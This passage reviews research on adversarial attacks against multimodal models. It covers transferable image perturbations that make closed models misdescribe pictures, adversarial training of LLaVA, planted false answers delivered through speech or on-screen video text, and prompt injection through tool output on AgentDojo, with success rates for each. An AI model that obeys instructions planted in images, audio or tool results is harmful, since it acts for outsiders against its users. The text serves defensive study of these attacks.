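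By contrast, a change δ to the representation itself shifts the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second network is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first, or 1.2% when H = 4,096, and it has the opposite sign half the time. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model more like a change to its representation than like a change to shared data. In their experiments, such attacks did transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned.

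Attacks that only make a model misdescribe a picture now transfer well. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues tested newer closed models in August 2026. They used only open models to alter 1,000 pictures by up to 16/255, then asked the closed models to describe the results.

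| Closed model | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new method succeeded 66.7% of the time on average. An attack counted as a success if another language model rated the attacked model's description at least 0.5 in similarity to a description of the attacker's target picture. This threshold is lenient, because a description can pass with the right main subject but the wrong details. Chance matches must still be rare, since one of the older methods scored only 0.1% on six slightly earlier closed models. The attack could also change each pixel by up to twice the 8/255 limit that many robustness tests use.

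Simple image processing helped only a little. On 100 pictures and those six earlier models, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after the best of six defences. The attacker did not adapt to any of the defences, so these figures are favourable to them.

Other image attacks still transfer badly. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies images that make a safety filter reject harmless content. They worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the filter the attacker optimised against, but 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on other filters, which use different image encoders.

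The attacker's goal probably explains much of the difference. Encoders trained on similar pictures represent a bus in broadly similar ways, so an image that resembles a bus to several open encoders may also resemble one to a closed model. There is less reason to expect the same image features to trigger a particular behaviour or filter in different models. Jia and colleagues also used five open models together, which makes the attack less likely to depend on a quirk of one encoder. Keeping a model closed therefore no longer gives much protection against misdescription, but results for one kind of image attack do not carry over to another.

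### Adversarial training inside a multimodal model

Until recently, most defences hardened the image encoder on its own and then put it back into the multimodal model. To keep the language model working, the new encoder's features had to stay close to the old one's. Malik and colleagues dropped this restriction. They trained LLaVA to use an encoder that had been adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions. In a further step, they adversarially trained the multimodal model itself, using three-step attacks of up to 4/255 on the images.

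The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions about images. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The attack is the strongest in the study, with a budget of 8/255.

| Version of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
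| Ordinary encoder, then adversarial training | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| Encoder hardened separately (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder, then adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Most of the robustness gain came from the robust encoder. Adversarial training of the whole model then raised scores by 1.9 points on attacked captions and 4.3 percentage points on attacked questions, but lowered them by 4.0 points and 2.5 percentage points on clean ones. Without a robust encoder, the same training ruined the model's clean performance and gave no protection. The training worked best with the robust encoder frozen, and when Malik and colleagues updated the encoder too, the score on attacked captions fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

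Replacing the encoder in these experiments raised the caption score under attack from 1.1 to 41.6, although Arokiaraj and colleagues expect defences in the encoder to be insufficient. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the language model determines whether an attack succeeds. Both parts probably matter, and the language model gets little usable information about the input when the encoder passes on badly corrupted features.

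The loss of accuracy on clean inputs can also be smaller than the table suggests. A larger version of the robust encoder, without the further adversarial training, scored 100.0 on clean captions and 44.2 on attacked ones. Its size may hide some of the loss, because a larger ordinary encoder might have scored even higher. High clean accuracy also does not guarantee robustness. Fox and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision answered fewer questions correctly than LLaVA on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack.

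Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each picture before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA. This raised the scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker prepared for the noise by averaging over many noisy copies. They recommend this defense only against attackers who do not know the system's exact processing, because it did not hold against fully adaptive attacks.

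Even the best version in the table loses more than half of its caption score under attack. The scores under attack are also only upper bounds. The joint certificates for text and image guarantee robustness only to much smaller changes.

### The same false answer as text, speech or writing on the screen

Attacks with planted content allow a fairer comparison of channels because the attacker can put the same message into each. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, planted a wrong answer in the text prompt, in speech mixed into a video's soundtrack, or in writing on its frames. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer on WorldSense, a multiple-choice test about videos. The first column of figures shows how often the model chose that answer without an attack.

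| Model | No attack | Text prompt | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 76.9% | 60.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 36.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 53.8% | 43.4% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 46.6% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

The most vulnerable channel varied by model. Attacks through the text prompt did the most damage in two of the four models, and attacks through on-screen text did the most in the other two. Attacks through speech did the least damage in three. The prompt may also be harder for an attacker to reach, since anyone who supplies a video can add speech or writing to it.

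The task and the wording mattered more than the channel. In MMA-Bench, the model names an object it sees or hears, and a planted message names a wrong one. The three Gemini models each gave the planted answer at most 12.2% of the time, whichever channel carried the message, and on-screen text was the most effective channel for all three. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the planted message much more often, and most often when the message came as text.

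A false message in one channel can also make a model's answers about another less accurate. A false spoken message alone lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on questions about the picture from 76.7% to 63.8%, although the frames had not changed. On those questions, the model gave the planted answer 24.3% of the time after a spoken message, 50.3% after a written one and 83.1% when the two agreed.

The speech hardly affected PandaGPT, an older model, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to its poor speech recognition. A model that can't understand an input channel is immune to messages in it, but also can't use it. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) similarly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o's audio model were vulnerable to a wider range of spoken instructions than some lighter models. However, more capable models are not always more vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the spoken wrong answer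 less often than the smaller Gemini models in the table.

### Instructions work better as text

A planted instruction works only if the model follows it, and text has a clear advantage here. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German, one as text and the other as a picture of text. Every model could follow either instruction when given it alone. When the two conflicted, the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the picture.

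They used this difference to build a defence that converts all untrusted text into images before the model reads it. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks with software tools and an attacker hides instructions in the tools' output. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded, first with seven fixed attacks and then, on banking tasks only, with a large pool of attacks from two automated search methods and 144 hours of work by seven human experts. For the pool, an attacker's goal counted as reached if any attack achieved it.

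| Model | Fixed attacks, as text | Fixed attacks, as picture | Pooled attacks, as text | Pooled attacks, as picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 41.5% | – | – |
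| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100% | 97.8% |

Pictures were never easier to exploit than text in these tests. For the two most resistant models, success rates differed little between text and pictures, and the pooled attacks still reached between a tenth and a fifth of their goals. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had almost no resistance to attacks through either channel. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks greatly underestimated the risk, since success through text rose from 1.5% with those attacks to 97.6% with the larger pool. A single injection score for that model would also hide the tenfold difference between text and pictures.

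Audio showed the same pattern on a second benchmark, with instructions hidden in documents. Attacks on GPT-Audio-Mini succeeded 27.3% of the time when the document was text, but only 1.3% when it was speech. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% for text and 15.8% for speech. Both models still answered most questions about the spoken documents correctly, so they had understood them.

These tests covered text that a program rendered in plain black on white. An attacker who supplies a whole screenshot or photograph controls its layout and every pixel, and could combine a written instruction with small hidden changes. Zhang and colleagues state that their defence offers no protection against such images. Their results show that the same words are less effective as an attack in a picture than as text, but they don't establish that an agent is safe when it works from screenshots.

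### Trust and input dimension

Attacks usually became weaker when the instruction was turned into a picture of the text. The words were the same, but the model was less likely to treat them as a command. A short instruction is a few dozen tokens, while a picture of it contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the attacks should have become much stronger if input dimension drove this risk.

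Zhang and colleagues trace this to instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The instructions there are nearly all text, while images mostly appear as things to describe. They compared open models before and after instruction tuning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of attacks through text rose from 2.4% to 69.0%, while that of attacks through images rose only from 0% to 4.8%.

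They then fine-tuned three open models on harmless instructions rendered as pictures. The success rate of attacks through pictures rose by 13 to 19 percentage points, although the training contained no attacks and the pictures had no more pixels than before. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different models, because only the training changed. It also suggests that the safety advantage of pictures may not last. Companies increasingly want agents that operate a computer from screenshots or take spoken orders, and training for those tasks could teach a model to obey instructions in images and sound.

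Prior work reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that models are often worse at refusing harmful requests presented as images, because safety training also concentrates on text. Weaker obedience to instructions in images therefore doesn't imply stronger safeguards.

A model cannot solve the problem by ignoring the channel. An assistant that summarises emails, for example, has to read them, including any instructions planted in them. It has to use the content as information without following those instructions, which is harder than ignoring an input. Controls outside the model can help, such as a system that prevents data from an email from triggering a payment, whatever the model outputs. Zhang and colleagues note that such designs can offer stronger guarantees, some of them provable, but take more work to build.

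The risk a new channel adds therefore depends on who can put content into it and what the system is allowed to do in response. If an assistant treats every voice as its user's, a microphone that picks up strangers' voices lets them give it instructions, however few audio samples it records. An assistant that reads web pages is exposed to planted instructions even without image input. Adding images gives the same outsiders a second place to plant instructions and lets them make small, optimised changes that text hardly allows.
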